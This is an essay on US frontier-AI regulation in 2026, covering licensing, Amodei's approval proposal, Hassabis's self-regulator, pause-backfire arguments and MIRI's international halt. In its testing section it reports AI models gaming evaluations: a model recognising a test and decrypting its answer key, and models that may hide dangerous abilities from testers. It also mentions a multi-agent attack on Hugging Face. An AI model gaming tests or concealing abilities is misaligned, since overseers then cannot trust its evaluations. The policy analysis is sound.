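A threat to revoke an AI developer's licence might not be very credible. Hospitals and banks that rely on the company's models would suddenly lose them, so a regulator would hesitate, much as bank supervisors hesitate to close a huge bank. A smaller penalty would be more credible, such as forbidding the company to train its next model while letting it keep running its current ones.

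*Certified Safe* uses aircraft as its example because of their safety record. When the paper appeared in 2024, American commercial aviation had recorded only two deaths since 2010, though a collision over Washington killed 67 people the following January. But approval protects the public only if the regulator can check what the company tells it. The Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX after letting Boeing's own employees do much of the checking, and two of those planes crashed abroad in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

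### How this differs from licensing a plumber

An occupational licence concerns a worker's skill in serving clients who chose to hire them, while a licence for AI developers concerns the harm a product might do to people who never dealt with the company. Online reviews may tell customers as much about a plumber as a licence does, but they can't protect anyone from a virus that a stranger designed with a chatbot's help.

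Kleiner and Soltas estimate that occupational licensing destroys about 12% of an occupation's value, but this figure is a poor guide to the effects of licensing AI developers. Most of that loss fell on workers who had to spend time on extra training, and a company applying to train a model has no similar burden. AI developers also wouldn't normally sit on the board that judged their competitors, unless Congress copied that feature of state licensing boards.

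A developer licence is more dangerous to competition than a plumber's licence because there are so few frontier developers. If a regulator wrongly rejects one of five, customers have only four left to choose from, whereas they would still have thousands of plumbers if a board wrongly rejected one.

### From Altman's licence to Amodei's approval

In May 2023 Altman proposed to the Senate an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. He also wanted independent audits and tests of whether a model could copy itself. Later that month Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed licensing both the most capable models and the data centres that run them. Microsoft rents out data centres, so it might have gained from a rule that kept powerful models in licensed ones, though such a rule could also make the models' weights harder to steal.

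In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework for regulating AI, including an independent body to license developers. Congress didn't enact it, and OpenAI became less enthusiastic about licensing. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI.

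The idea of requiring government approval for AI returned in June 2026, after President Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI that relied on voluntary cooperation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted the government to go further and require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

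His November essay extends this to a developer's internal work. A developer would have to assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it. The government could block any of these steps.

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile but detailed account of the plan, adds that the government would have to follow a defined administrative process before blocking anything. A qualified agency would also set capability thresholds and the safety measures a model needs to pass each one. It could block a model that lacked those measures even if nobody had identified an imminent danger. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power but, as Diario TI observes, doesn't specify the thresholds.

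This is approval regulation rather than a developer licence, because a company refused approval for one model could try again with another. The difference may be small in practice for a company training only one new model.

AI companies disagree about how much power the government should have. Diario TI reports that within hours of Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman published a plan to limit superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) through standards agreed among companies, with no specific role for the government. Some legislators want stricter limits than Amodei does. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

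### A self-regulator for the industry

In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed something between an agreement among companies and a government agency. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal commission.

Developers would give the new body their frontier models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for cyber and biological dangers, and for attempts to deceive people or get around safeguards. Submission would be voluntary at first. If the tests proved reliable, frontier models would later have to pass them before deployment in the United States, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. Start-ups and universities with less capable models would be exempt.

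Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’* reports that Hassabis expects the industry to fund the body and wants independent experts and representatives of open-source developers on its board. Industry funding might help the body pay enough to attract good testers. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so few of them can threaten its budget. But if five AI companies shared the new body's cost equally, any one of them could remove a fifth of the money by leaving. A compulsory levy would solve this, and Congress would have to create it.

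In remarks that Freedom Bunker quotes, Sacks calls the self-regulatory label on Hassabis's proposed body a "fig leaf" for a new government agency. Karpf has the opposite worry, that the industry would police itself. Who is right would depend on who appointed the board and whether the government could overrule it.

Sacks also warns that the FAA and the FDA take years to approve a product. Hassabis's 30-day review would be far shorter, but review periods can grow, as the FDA's did after 1962.

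The body would define a frontier model by its scores on a set of benchmarks (standard tests of ability), which it would update regularly. Benchmarks might identify a dangerous model that was trained with too little computing power to meet a computing threshold. However, a developer whose model was close to the qualifying score would have a reason to make it score badly.

### Does frontier AI meet the conditions for approval?

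Daniel Carpenter co-edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* and has written a history of the FDA. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell examined whether approval regulation would suit frontier models, and they doubted that simply copying drug approval would. The conditions that matter in their analysis include an identifiable product, a manageable number of identifiable firms, tests that measure the risk, and testing and development that a regulator can observe.

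Frontier AI only partly meets the condition that the product be identifiable. A pill contains the same molecule in every pharmacy, and a regulator can likewise check that two copies of a model have identical weights. But what a model can do also depends on the tools and instructions it gets, and on how many copies work together. The break-in at Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents exchanging messages, so a test of one agent might have missed the danger. An approval would have to cover both the model and the ways the company lets people use it, and the company would need new approval for a big change to either.

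The firms covered by the law are easy to identify if it applies to training runs of around 10^27 operations, because few companies can afford them. Identifying who is covered is harder when other people modify a published model. Carpenter and Ezell worry that a developer, a cloud provider and a small company that adapts the model might each contribute to the same accident.

Testing is the weakest point of a licensing system. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report*, which a large group of experts wrote with the backing of about 30 governments, warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. The following month, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had cheated on two questions in a test of web research. The model guessed that it was being tested, identified the test, and decrypted the answer key.

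Some test results are useful even when models can recognise that they are being tested. If a model shows a tester how to break into a secure network, the tester knows it has that ability. But a model that seems harmless may either lack the ability or be hiding it. A regulator can therefore rely more on evidence that a model is dangerous than on evidence that it is safe, which is a problem for a system that approves models when they pass.

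An approval law could at least let the government choose who runs the tests. Developers now run them themselves or choose the assessor, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026).

Regulators can observe AI development better than they could a year or two ago, but not well enough. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But Anthropic withheld much of the evidence from the public for commercial reasons, Diario TI reports. thezvi adds that AI companies haven't fully given evaluators the "employee-like access" they promised, because they want to protect trade secrets.

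A statute could require that access, but it would need to cover training and internal use, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so before anyone had submitted them for approval. Drug law offers a precedent. Since the 1960s, companies have needed the FDA's permission to test a new drug on people, and the corresponding rule for AI would require permission to run the most dangerous tests.

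The number of frontier firms is manageable, at least in the United States, but the number of models is growing quickly. Google alone released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If each had required 30 days of testing, several would have been in review at once.

Open-weight developers create a bigger problem. Hot Air reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index in November. A general index may be a poor measure of skill with pathogens. Other estimates also show a larger gap. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind.

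If that's roughly right, an American regulator that blocks a dangerous ability delays its spread by about half a year. The delay is worth little unless people use it, for example to patch software or stockpile vaccines.

Frontier AI clearly meets one of the five conditions today, identifiable firms, and only for the largest training runs. It partly meets three others. It does worst on the tests, which an approval regime depends on most. Carpenter and Ezell thought governments could learn from milder rules and improve the tests first. That is a good argument against copying the FDA immediately, but Amodei would reply that development is now too fast for years of preparation.

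### The critics of licensing

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a June 2023 essay that licensing is neither feasible nor effective. The cost of building AI of a given capability falls quickly, they wrote, so more and more people can build it. Governments would need the cooperation of every country and intrusive surveillance of computers to restrict it to a few licensed developers. They also argued that licensing could make society more fragile, because if most applications rely on a few approved models, a flaw in one of them affects everybody.

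Each level of AI ability has since spread within months, as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. But the cost of reaching the frontier has risen so far that only a few companies can do it, and a regulator could still supervise them. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong against a licence meant to prevent others from ever having a dangerous ability, but much weaker against one meant to find the ability early, while only a few companies have it.

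In a 2024 essay they added that safety isn't a property of a model. Their example is a persuasive email, which could be honest marketing or part of a fraud, and the model writing it lacks the information to distinguish the two. Approval tests can do little to prevent that kind of misuse. They are more useful for abilities that few people need for legitimate purposes, such as making a known pathogen spread more easily.

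Neel Guha and colleagues examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024). They warned that licensing could concentrate the market further, and doubted that the government had the expertise to decide who deserved a licence, since fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs took government jobs.

Their concern about expertise looks even more serious in late 2026. Amodei names CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, as the sort of agency that could set his thresholds. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the centre as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. Its staff were reporting to the White House. If Congress gave such an agency the power to block models without giving it more people and independence, the companies would probably be explaining their own test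 results to it, as Boeing did with the FAA.

Congress could fund the agency with fees. Drug companies have paid the FDA to review their applications since 1992, and the FDA used the money to hire reviewers and work faster. But the FDA negotiates the terms with the industry every five years, which gives companies a regular chance to ask for easier treatment. A levy that Congress set without such negotiations would raise the same money and give companies less influence over the agency.

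In a 2023 article for the Federalist Society, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, both critics of heavy technology regulation, argued that an "FDA for algorithms" would bring delay, paperwork and politics into an industry that improves its products continually. They thought many small companies, unlike large ones, would be unable to cope. They preferred to enforce existing laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products, and to add rules only where those laws left a gap.

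Supporters reply that a threshold, such as the 10^26 operations in the California and New York laws, can spare small companies, and that fees are trivial next to the cost of training a frontier model. These points answer the complaint about paperwork quite well.

The risk that a regulator will block a model can hurt a newcomer more than an established company. Suppose a newcomer raises $1 billion to train its first frontier model, and there's a 10% chance that the regulator will refuse to let it release the model. The expected loss is $100 million, and investors may put their money elsewhere. An established company faces the same risk with each model, but it can keep selling its previous one while it fixes the problem. The regulator could reduce this disadvantage by stating the requirements before training begins and telling the company early if the model is likely to be refused.

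### Blocking a safe model or passing a dangerous one

Any approval regime will sometimes block safe models and approve dangerous ones. A stricter test lets through fewer dangerous models but blocks more safe ones.

Suppose, using invented figures, that companies submit 1,000 models for testing over many years, and that 10 of them would each cause $50 billion of harm if released. A safe model that fails the test is delayed by a month, which costs the public $1 billion, assuming the new model is worth $12 billion a year more to the public than the one it replaces. A moderate test catches 8 of the 10 dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. A strict test catches 9 but wrongly fails 40%.

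| Policy | Dangerous models blocked | Safe models blocked | Harm prevented | Cost of delaying safe models | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Moderate test | 8 | 99 | $400 billion | $99 billion | $301 billion |
| Strict test | 9 | 396 | $450 billion | $396 billion | $54 billion |
| Block everything | 10 | 990 | $500 billion | $990 billion | −$490 billion |

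The moderate test is worth having even though about 93% of the models it blocks are safe, because passing a dangerous model does fifty times as much harm as delaying a safe one. At that ratio, a regulator should block any model with more than about a 2% chance of being dangerous.

A regulator could defend the strict test because it, too, is better than no test. But compared with the moderate test, it catches only one more dangerous model and delays 297 more safe ones. Catching that model prevents $50 billion of harm, while the delays cost $297 billion. A critic can therefore accept a requirement for approval and still object to how strict the test is.

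If each dangerous model would cause more than $297 billion of harm, the strict test becomes better than the moderate one, and above $594 billion it would be best to block every model. People who expect a far larger catastrophe from AI therefore have a reason to prefer a halt to a licence. But the calculation assumes that a blocked model stays blocked and that nobody else releases a similar one, which becomes less plausible the longer the block lasts.

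It also assumes that the test works. If models learned to recognise the moderate test so well that it caught only 1 of the 10 dangerous ones, it would prevent $50 billion of harm but still cost $99 billion, and the public would be better off without it. Even if the test worked, it would cost $1,188 billion and do far more harm than good if a wrongly blocked company needed a year to win its appeal. A fast appeal could therefore be as valuable as a more accurate test.

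Officials don't give equal weight to the mistakes of approving a harmful product and blocking a good one. An official who approves a drug that kills people will face a congressional hearing, while patients who die waiting for a good drug rarely know whom to blame. The same pressure would make an AI regulator too strict. But AI companies are rich and have powerful friends, and presidents fear losing to China, which could make it too lenient. Nobody can say in advance which pressure would be stronger. The agency could at least publish its estimates of both kinds of mistake, so outsiders could see which way it was leaning.

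### The approval system that Congress didn't pass

By the summer of 2026, the American government was deciding who could use some frontier models, even without a licensing law. In June, its export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to *美国政府对前沿AI模型实施事实上的许可制度，GPT-5.6与Anthropic模型受限发布* (2026), an article from the Chinese business site Huxiu, officials feared that foreign militaries and intelligence services would use the models, and the restriction even covered foreign employees inside the United States.

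By late June the government had let Anthropic resume offering Mythos 5 to some cyber-defence organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, while talks about Fable 5 continued. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, whose names it had given to the government. Huxiu concludes that a voluntary testing scheme had in practice become a system of approval before release, but without clear standards for passing.

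The arrangement became more established over the following months and remained secret. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of a new federal process were confidential. In October the government still hadn't published its framework. Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* and says it was unclear even which models it covered.

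This kind of discretion is probably easier to capture than a statute. A company that wants a favourable decision from the Commerce Department needs to persuade a few officials rather than hundreds of legislators. Its competitors may never find out about the decision, whereas they could read a bill. Courts also have less control, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies.

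Discretion also lets officials punish a company for something unrelated to safety. Huxiu attributes the different treatment of OpenAI and Anthropic to a dispute over control. OpenAI had accepted the government's final say, though it opposed a permanent approval system. Anthropic had refused to support fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon had named it a supply-chain risk. This is one outlet's interpretation, and Amazon had reported a weakness in the safeguards, which is a more innocent explanation. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell which reason was decisive.

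Amazon's part in the episode suggests another risk, that a competitor could report a weakness to the same officials hoping to get a rival's product suspended. Amazon itself had no obvious reason to want the models offline, because it is a large investor in Anthropic.

Official discretion is probably more open to favouritism towards particular companies, but a statute is more likely to create a permanent barrier to entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board kept new trunk airlines out for forty years because the law required it to decide whether the public needed them. An informal favour, by contrast, may disappear with the official who granted it, and the June suspension ended within weeks. Congress can reduce the risk of a permanent barrier by writing narrow tests and an expiry date into the law. Nobody outside the government can do much about favouritism while the rules are secret.

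Some libertarian critics focus on the government's power over AI companies rather than on the companies themselves. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and threatens constitutionally protected speech. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complains that Amodei devotes pages to making AI safe and none to the officials who would hold the "kill switch".

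A statute could answer some of these objections. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, writes that it's unclear whether weights count as speech, but that any licensing system for them should include free-speech protections. The US Supreme Court set out such protections in 1965, when it held that a film censor had to decide quickly, go to court to enforce a ban, and bear the burden of proof there. The same rules for AI would make it much harder for an official to block a model because of its answers about an election.

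Congress may not decide soon. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own jurisdictions. If no bill passes, the companies will still need approval from government officials who haven't published their rules. A critic who wants to defeat Amodei's bill has to compare it with that system.

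## How a restriction on AI could raise the danger it is meant to reduce

Amodei's bill could be fairer and more open than the secret approvals it would replace but still make a catastrophe more likely. It would then fail to reduce the danger it was meant to address, even if it had no other drawbacks.

The most careful arguments that restricting AI could make it more dangerous come from people who think AI could do harm. In 2023 the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn wrote *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, four short stories meant as patterns to watch for rather than exact predictions. The same year, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* that a moratorium would increase the chance of a catastrophe in several ways. Dean Ball, who fears that the professions could capture an AI regulator, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he also worries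 about locking in bad institutions.

### Careful developers wait while others catch up

In one of 1a3orn's stories, a frightening film prompts the United States to shut down its AI companies. Some researchers move to India and Australia, China carries on, and within one to four years AI is as advanced as before, but in countries that care less about safety. Belrose expects much the same from any pause that leaves out a major country. Illegal labs would rent computers abroad, and the least cautious researchers would work for foreign companies, perhaps without leaving home. In *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten post summarizing the debate, Scott Alexander points out that the same thing can happen within a country, because the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey.

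Such a law backfires if it raises a careless developer's chance of building the first extremely powerful system by enough to outweigh any safety gains. Suppose a careful developer would have a 5% chance of causing a disaster with that system, and a careless one 15%. If the careless developer has a 20% chance of being first, the total risk is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%. Now suppose a law slows the careful developer, which uses the extra time to cut its own risk to 3%. The total risk still falls if the careless developer's chance of being first stays below one in three, but if that chance rises to one in two, the total risk rises to 9%.

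So the size of the careful developers' lead matters. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. ChinaTalk estimates the lead at six to seven months, and Mozilla put open-weight models only about four months behind.

These figures measure how long a follower takes to reach a point the leader has already reached. A follower can copy published methods and train its model on the answers of the leader's model, which is called distillation. If American companies stopped, Chinese developers would lose that help and might slow down, or they might attract more money and better researchers and speed up. Nobody knows which would happen, because the leaders have never all stopped.

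Chinese companies seem to be much further behind in chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that China's own chips are "probably many years behind", though he was defending American chip controls at the time and had a reason to say so. Very few companies control the supply. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest details. The United States and a few allies can therefore slow a Chinese developer without the Chinese government's consent.

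Amodei relies on this. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to cut off Chinese companies' remote access to data centres elsewhere. American companies would then have room to be careful. The government had already moved in that direction. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that a rule announced on 16 November requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States.

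Chip controls might backfire too, but more slowly. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they are allowed to buy, because they were trying to develop their own. If they succeed, the United States will lose its main way of slowing them down.

### The voluntary pauses of 2026

Recent delays at OpenAI and Anthropic are a small test of what happens when a leading company slows down. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026 and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. The Associated Press reported a further pause in September, and Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic then postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called that delay "very substantial", since American labs are seldom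 more than a few months apart.

Google kept releasing models through the autumn. The last of the four, Gemini 4 Neon, came out on 18 November, and Google says it ranks first on an index of coding agents. Anthropic didn't announce its delay until 30 November, so the delay can't have caused those releases. They show that a rival may not slow down when OpenAI does, but they don't show that it will speed up.

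The pauses were also partial. *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that both companies kept releasing their most advanced models and said they meant to slow the work, not stop it. So rivals had less of an opportunity than a full pause would have given them.

A company that slows down might persuade others to follow. Both companies took further steps to slow down after Amodei's September essay, although OpenAI had already begun to do so in response to the Hugging Face break-in. To measure the effect on Google, a researcher would need to know what Google had planned before its rivals slowed down, and Google has no reason to publish those plans. For now there's too little evidence to say whether the pauses sped up or slowed down anyone else.

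### Safety research without better models

Belrose thinks researchers make AI safe mainly by watching what a model does, correcting it and trying again. A pause in 2023 would have restricted them to GPT-4 and weaker models, which she thought developers could already control fairly well. She points to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when safety researchers had no general-purpose system to study. In her view, their theories mostly came to nothing, and some misled people. She also expects officials to start reviewing safety experiments to check whether they could make models more capable, which would slow the research further.

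Events since then partly support her. Researchers studying systems far stronger than GPT-4 learned that models can recognise tests and that hundreds of agents can cooperate in an attack, though the attack could not have happened without those systems. But another of her claims now looks less secure. She wrote that training would almost surely make a hidden plan to kill people less likely, which is harder to check in a model that can tell when someone is testing it.

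A halt today would also be quite unlike the years before 2020, because researchers could keep studying the models of 2026. And a delay can move people into safety work. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, but exempts safety research from the wait, and this delay did move people into safety work.

Safety research can slow down during a pause and still come out ahead. Researchers gain if

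f × P > c

where

- P is the length of the pause;
- f is the speed of safety research during the pause, as a fraction of its normal speed;
- c is the time researchers lose afterwards, because developers advance faster than they would have without the pause.

If research runs at half speed during a one-year pause, researchers get an extra six months' worth of work done before the dangerous systems arrive. The pause leaves them worse off only if faster AI progress afterwards takes away more than that. So slower research isn't enough to make a pause backfire, unless the work done during it is misleading, and Belrose's argument also depends on a jump in AI progress when the pause ends.

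Nobody has good estimates of f or c, so the evidence can't settle whether a pause would help safety research overall.

### A sudden jump when the pause ends

If a law banned bigger training runs, engineers would keep improving chips. Once the ban ended, developers could use all the improvements at once, and AI might advance too quickly for anyone to notice and fix problems. People in the field call this a hardware overhang.

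Belrose assumes that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, as it did from 2006 to 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. It would buy about a third more after one year, and about 7% more after the 90-day wait that Amodei proposes. The argument is therefore much stronger against a long pause than against a short wait.

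Developers would come out of a pause with more chips as well as better ones, because they would keep buying them to run the models they already had. After one year, a developer could have several times as many chips as before. But investors might pay for fewer data centres if nobody could use them to train a bigger model. It is hard to predict which effect would be larger.

Governments could raise the limit gradually instead of lifting it overnight, but Belrose doubts they would manage it. She expects the end of a pause to become a political fight that has little to do with the state of safety research, and countries that hadn't paused would be catching up in the meantime.

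Her argument also assumes that progress would otherwise be gradual. One of her reasons is that each extra dollar of computing power improves a model less than the one before. But if AI that does its own research would cause a sudden jump anyway, a pause wouldn't replace a safe path with a dangerous one.

### Rules about the wrong danger

In another of 1a3orn's stories, Alice works on a company's safety team and thinks its new model may have dangerous abilities nobody has found. Her manager orders her to stop looking because the model has become slightly worse at recognising people with facial tattoos or heavy piercings. An outdated law requires the company to fix that, and the safety team is responsible for compliance.

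A restriction would increase the danger in this way only if the company is short of safety experts and unwilling to hire other people for the legal work, and the law is slow to change. The shortage is realistic, because good safety researchers are much scarcer than money in this industry.

Ball argues that rules written now may become outdated because AI companies want their models to keep learning while they work. If a model does this by reading a very long record of its past tasks, existing rules would mostly still make sense. But if it changes its own weights as it works, the version a regulator tested before release would no longer exist. Ball doesn't want legislators to commit to rules before they know which method companies will use.

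Amodei's plan for an agency that sets the thresholds would help with this, because the agency could change them without waiting for Congress. But the plan wouldn't solve Alice's problem if the agency prioritized the wrong things. Nobody can say how common her problem is without more evidence. Companies could provide some by publishing how their safety staff spent their time before and after California's SB 53 took effect.

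### Research outside the big companies

In the last of 1a3orn's stories, Congress bans training models above a certain size without a licence. Every useful open-weight model becomes illegal, and everybody has to buy from three giant companies. The law also ends the safety research that outsiders could do by looking inside the models.

A customer who rents a model over the internet sees only its answers, but a researcher who has the weights can examine how the model produced them and change parts of it to test the effect. Belrose considers this a huge advantage, one that neuroscientists studying a living brain don't have. If open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, independent researchers can study models nearly as advanced as those the companies study, and criminals can use them too.

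A law could protect much of this research by covering only models that fail a specific test, such as one for help with pathogens, or by giving approved researchers access to closed models. But in 1a3orn's second story, which is about that kind of approval, officials refuse a small group computing time for a harmless experiment on how models work. The defence companies Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril get what they ask for, because the forms suit them and they already know the officials. Granting research requests automatically if officials don't answer within 30 days would make this less likely.

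Already published models would stay available, so the restriction would do little damage to research at first and more as those models became outdated. Whether the restriction would make the public safer overall depends on how many attacks it prevented, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

### More power for governments and armies

The story about the defence companies also illustrates a larger fear, that a law would restrict civilians and exempt the armed forces. The armed forces would then have the most powerful models, and outsiders know least about the models the military holds. Such an exemption is realistic, because the EU's AI Act already excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

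Ball, who spent five months in the White House as the main staff writer of its AI Action Plan, saw the American military struggling to use AI at all. He thinks connecting its equipment to a common system could take 15 to 20 years. That makes it unlikely that next year's legislation would lead to a robot army. But a government could abuse a powerful model much sooner by using it for surveillance.

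Belrose goes further and would oppose a pause even if every country joined it. She thinks a body strong enough to enforce it would make a permanent worldwide tyranny too likely. Advocates of a halt reply that the present course is worse, because whoever controls the first superintelligence might become more powerful than any government. Both sides are guessing about institutions that don't exist, and we can't tell from the evidence which danger is greater.

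### Acting too early or too late

Ball worries that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early choices shape later ones and become hard to reverse. For instance, a law that suppressed open-weight models could leave a few companies with enormous power, which he went into AI policy to prevent. He admits he could be wrong and that open-weight models might turn out to be terrible. He wants governments to take small steps until they know more.

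He objects to acting on weak evidence, and his objection weakens as the evidence improves. Mathematicians are practically certain that a good enough quantum computer could break today's encryption, so he approves of replacing it in advance. He also changed his mind about frontier AI. He opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. About a month after the bill's final amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasoned through problems before answering, and the speed of progress this implied helped persuade him to support the milder SB 53 a year later.

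Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ball, answered that a government that waits for clear evidence may have no time left to act. He said that passing an imperfect rule early would at least let officials see how it worked and fix it, though he granted that they often don't. Ball replied that a democratic government should mostly react to what people want, and that it's very hard for the American government to act in advance.

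Waiting can also make a bad outcome hard to reverse. Ball is right that bad institutions are hard to get rid of, but a published model is even harder to get rid of. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, controlling training is no longer enough, and governments have to control everyone who might run a copy.

### Which restrictions each argument counts against

| How the rule could backfire | Most exposed | Least exposed | What the evidence supports |
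|---|---|---|---|
| Less careful developers take the lead | A long halt in one country | Short delays, or rules that rivals must also follow | Probably a backfire for a long American halt, unknown for a few weeks' delay |
| Safety research slows | Limits on how capable a model may be | Tests and audits | Unknown |
| Progress jumps afterwards | Long limits on training that end suddenly | Waits of a few weeks | Worse with length, but the size is unknown |
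| Staff work on the wrong danger | Detailed statutes that nobody updates | Liability | Plausible, but unmeasured |
| Outsiders can't study models | Bans on publishing weights | Rules for closed models only | Bad for research, unknown for safety overall |
| Governments gain too much power | Secret approvals and a worldwide halt | Disclosure, or approval with court review | Unknown |
| Early mistakes become permanent | Broad laws with no expiry date | Narrow laws that expire | Plausible, and stronger when the danger is unclear |

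The argument about misdirected staff applies to some extent to every rule that requires paperwork, because staff have to spend time on it. The other arguments depend much more on whether other countries take part, how long the rule lasts and how well officials can enforce it. None of the arguments shows that restricting AI always raises the danger.

### What an international halt would forbid

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree that a national halt wouldn't be enough. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. An American law would only change who built it. They want an international agreement instead.

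Their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has published a draft of one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Their agreement would set these limits:

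- Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 operations, about a thousandth of what the leading models use now.
- Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need permission and monitoring, and smaller runs would be free.
- Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip, outside a monitored building. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Researchers couldn't work on making general AI more capable, though they could still develop systems for a single purpose, such as driving a car.

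People could keep using existing models. But DeepSeek couldn't legally have trained its R1 model of early 2025 under this agreement, because the training took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

The limit on chips makes cheating slow. By a rough calculation, 16 H100s running day and night would need two to five years to perform 10^24 operations. The ban on research is meant to stop better methods from undoing this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, after three years a legal run of 10^24 operations would do as much as a run 27 times larger does today. They regret having to restrict research and admit that the restrictions might have to be fairly broad within AI.

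### How governments would check

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, whereas the MIRI plan depends on them. It would work roughly like this:

1. Intelligence agencies and police find the chips that already exist, using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections.
2. Inspectors track new chips from the factory onwards, which is feasible while so few companies make them.
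3. Inspectors in data centres check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this work.
4. Governments interview the researchers who could secretly improve AI. Scher and colleagues think there are only thousands or tens of thousands of them.
5. If a country refuses to join or cheats, the others cut off its chips and impose sanctions. If that fails, they may do whatever it takes to disrupt the project. Yudkowsky has written that they should be willing to destroy a data centre by airstrike.

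The halt would end once researchers had a multi-year record of solving AI safety problems and had agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence. That could take decades.

If governments could enforce all this, less careful developers couldn't take the lead, and officials could control how quickly anyone used the stockpiled chips afterwards. But a worldwide halt would make several of the other problems worse, because it would restrict open research far more than a testing law would and give governments much more power over computers and the people who program them. Scher and colleagues accept that someone could abuse the system, but argue that without it perhaps one to ten people would end up controlling a superintelligence.

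Companies can now improve a model's answers without a bigger training run, by letting it compute for longer before it responds. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that their plan would probably work if governments adopted it soon, but that changes like this could make it less effective.

The book proposes allowing no more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without monitoring. Collier's review, *More Was Possible*, says that mainstream safety organisations regard these limits as impossible to carry out and ruinous for the economy. Collier also thinks the book's argument depends on AI improving so suddenly that people get only one chance to make it safe. If progress is gradual, they can learn from weaker systems. Yudkowsky denies that his argument depends on sudden improvement.

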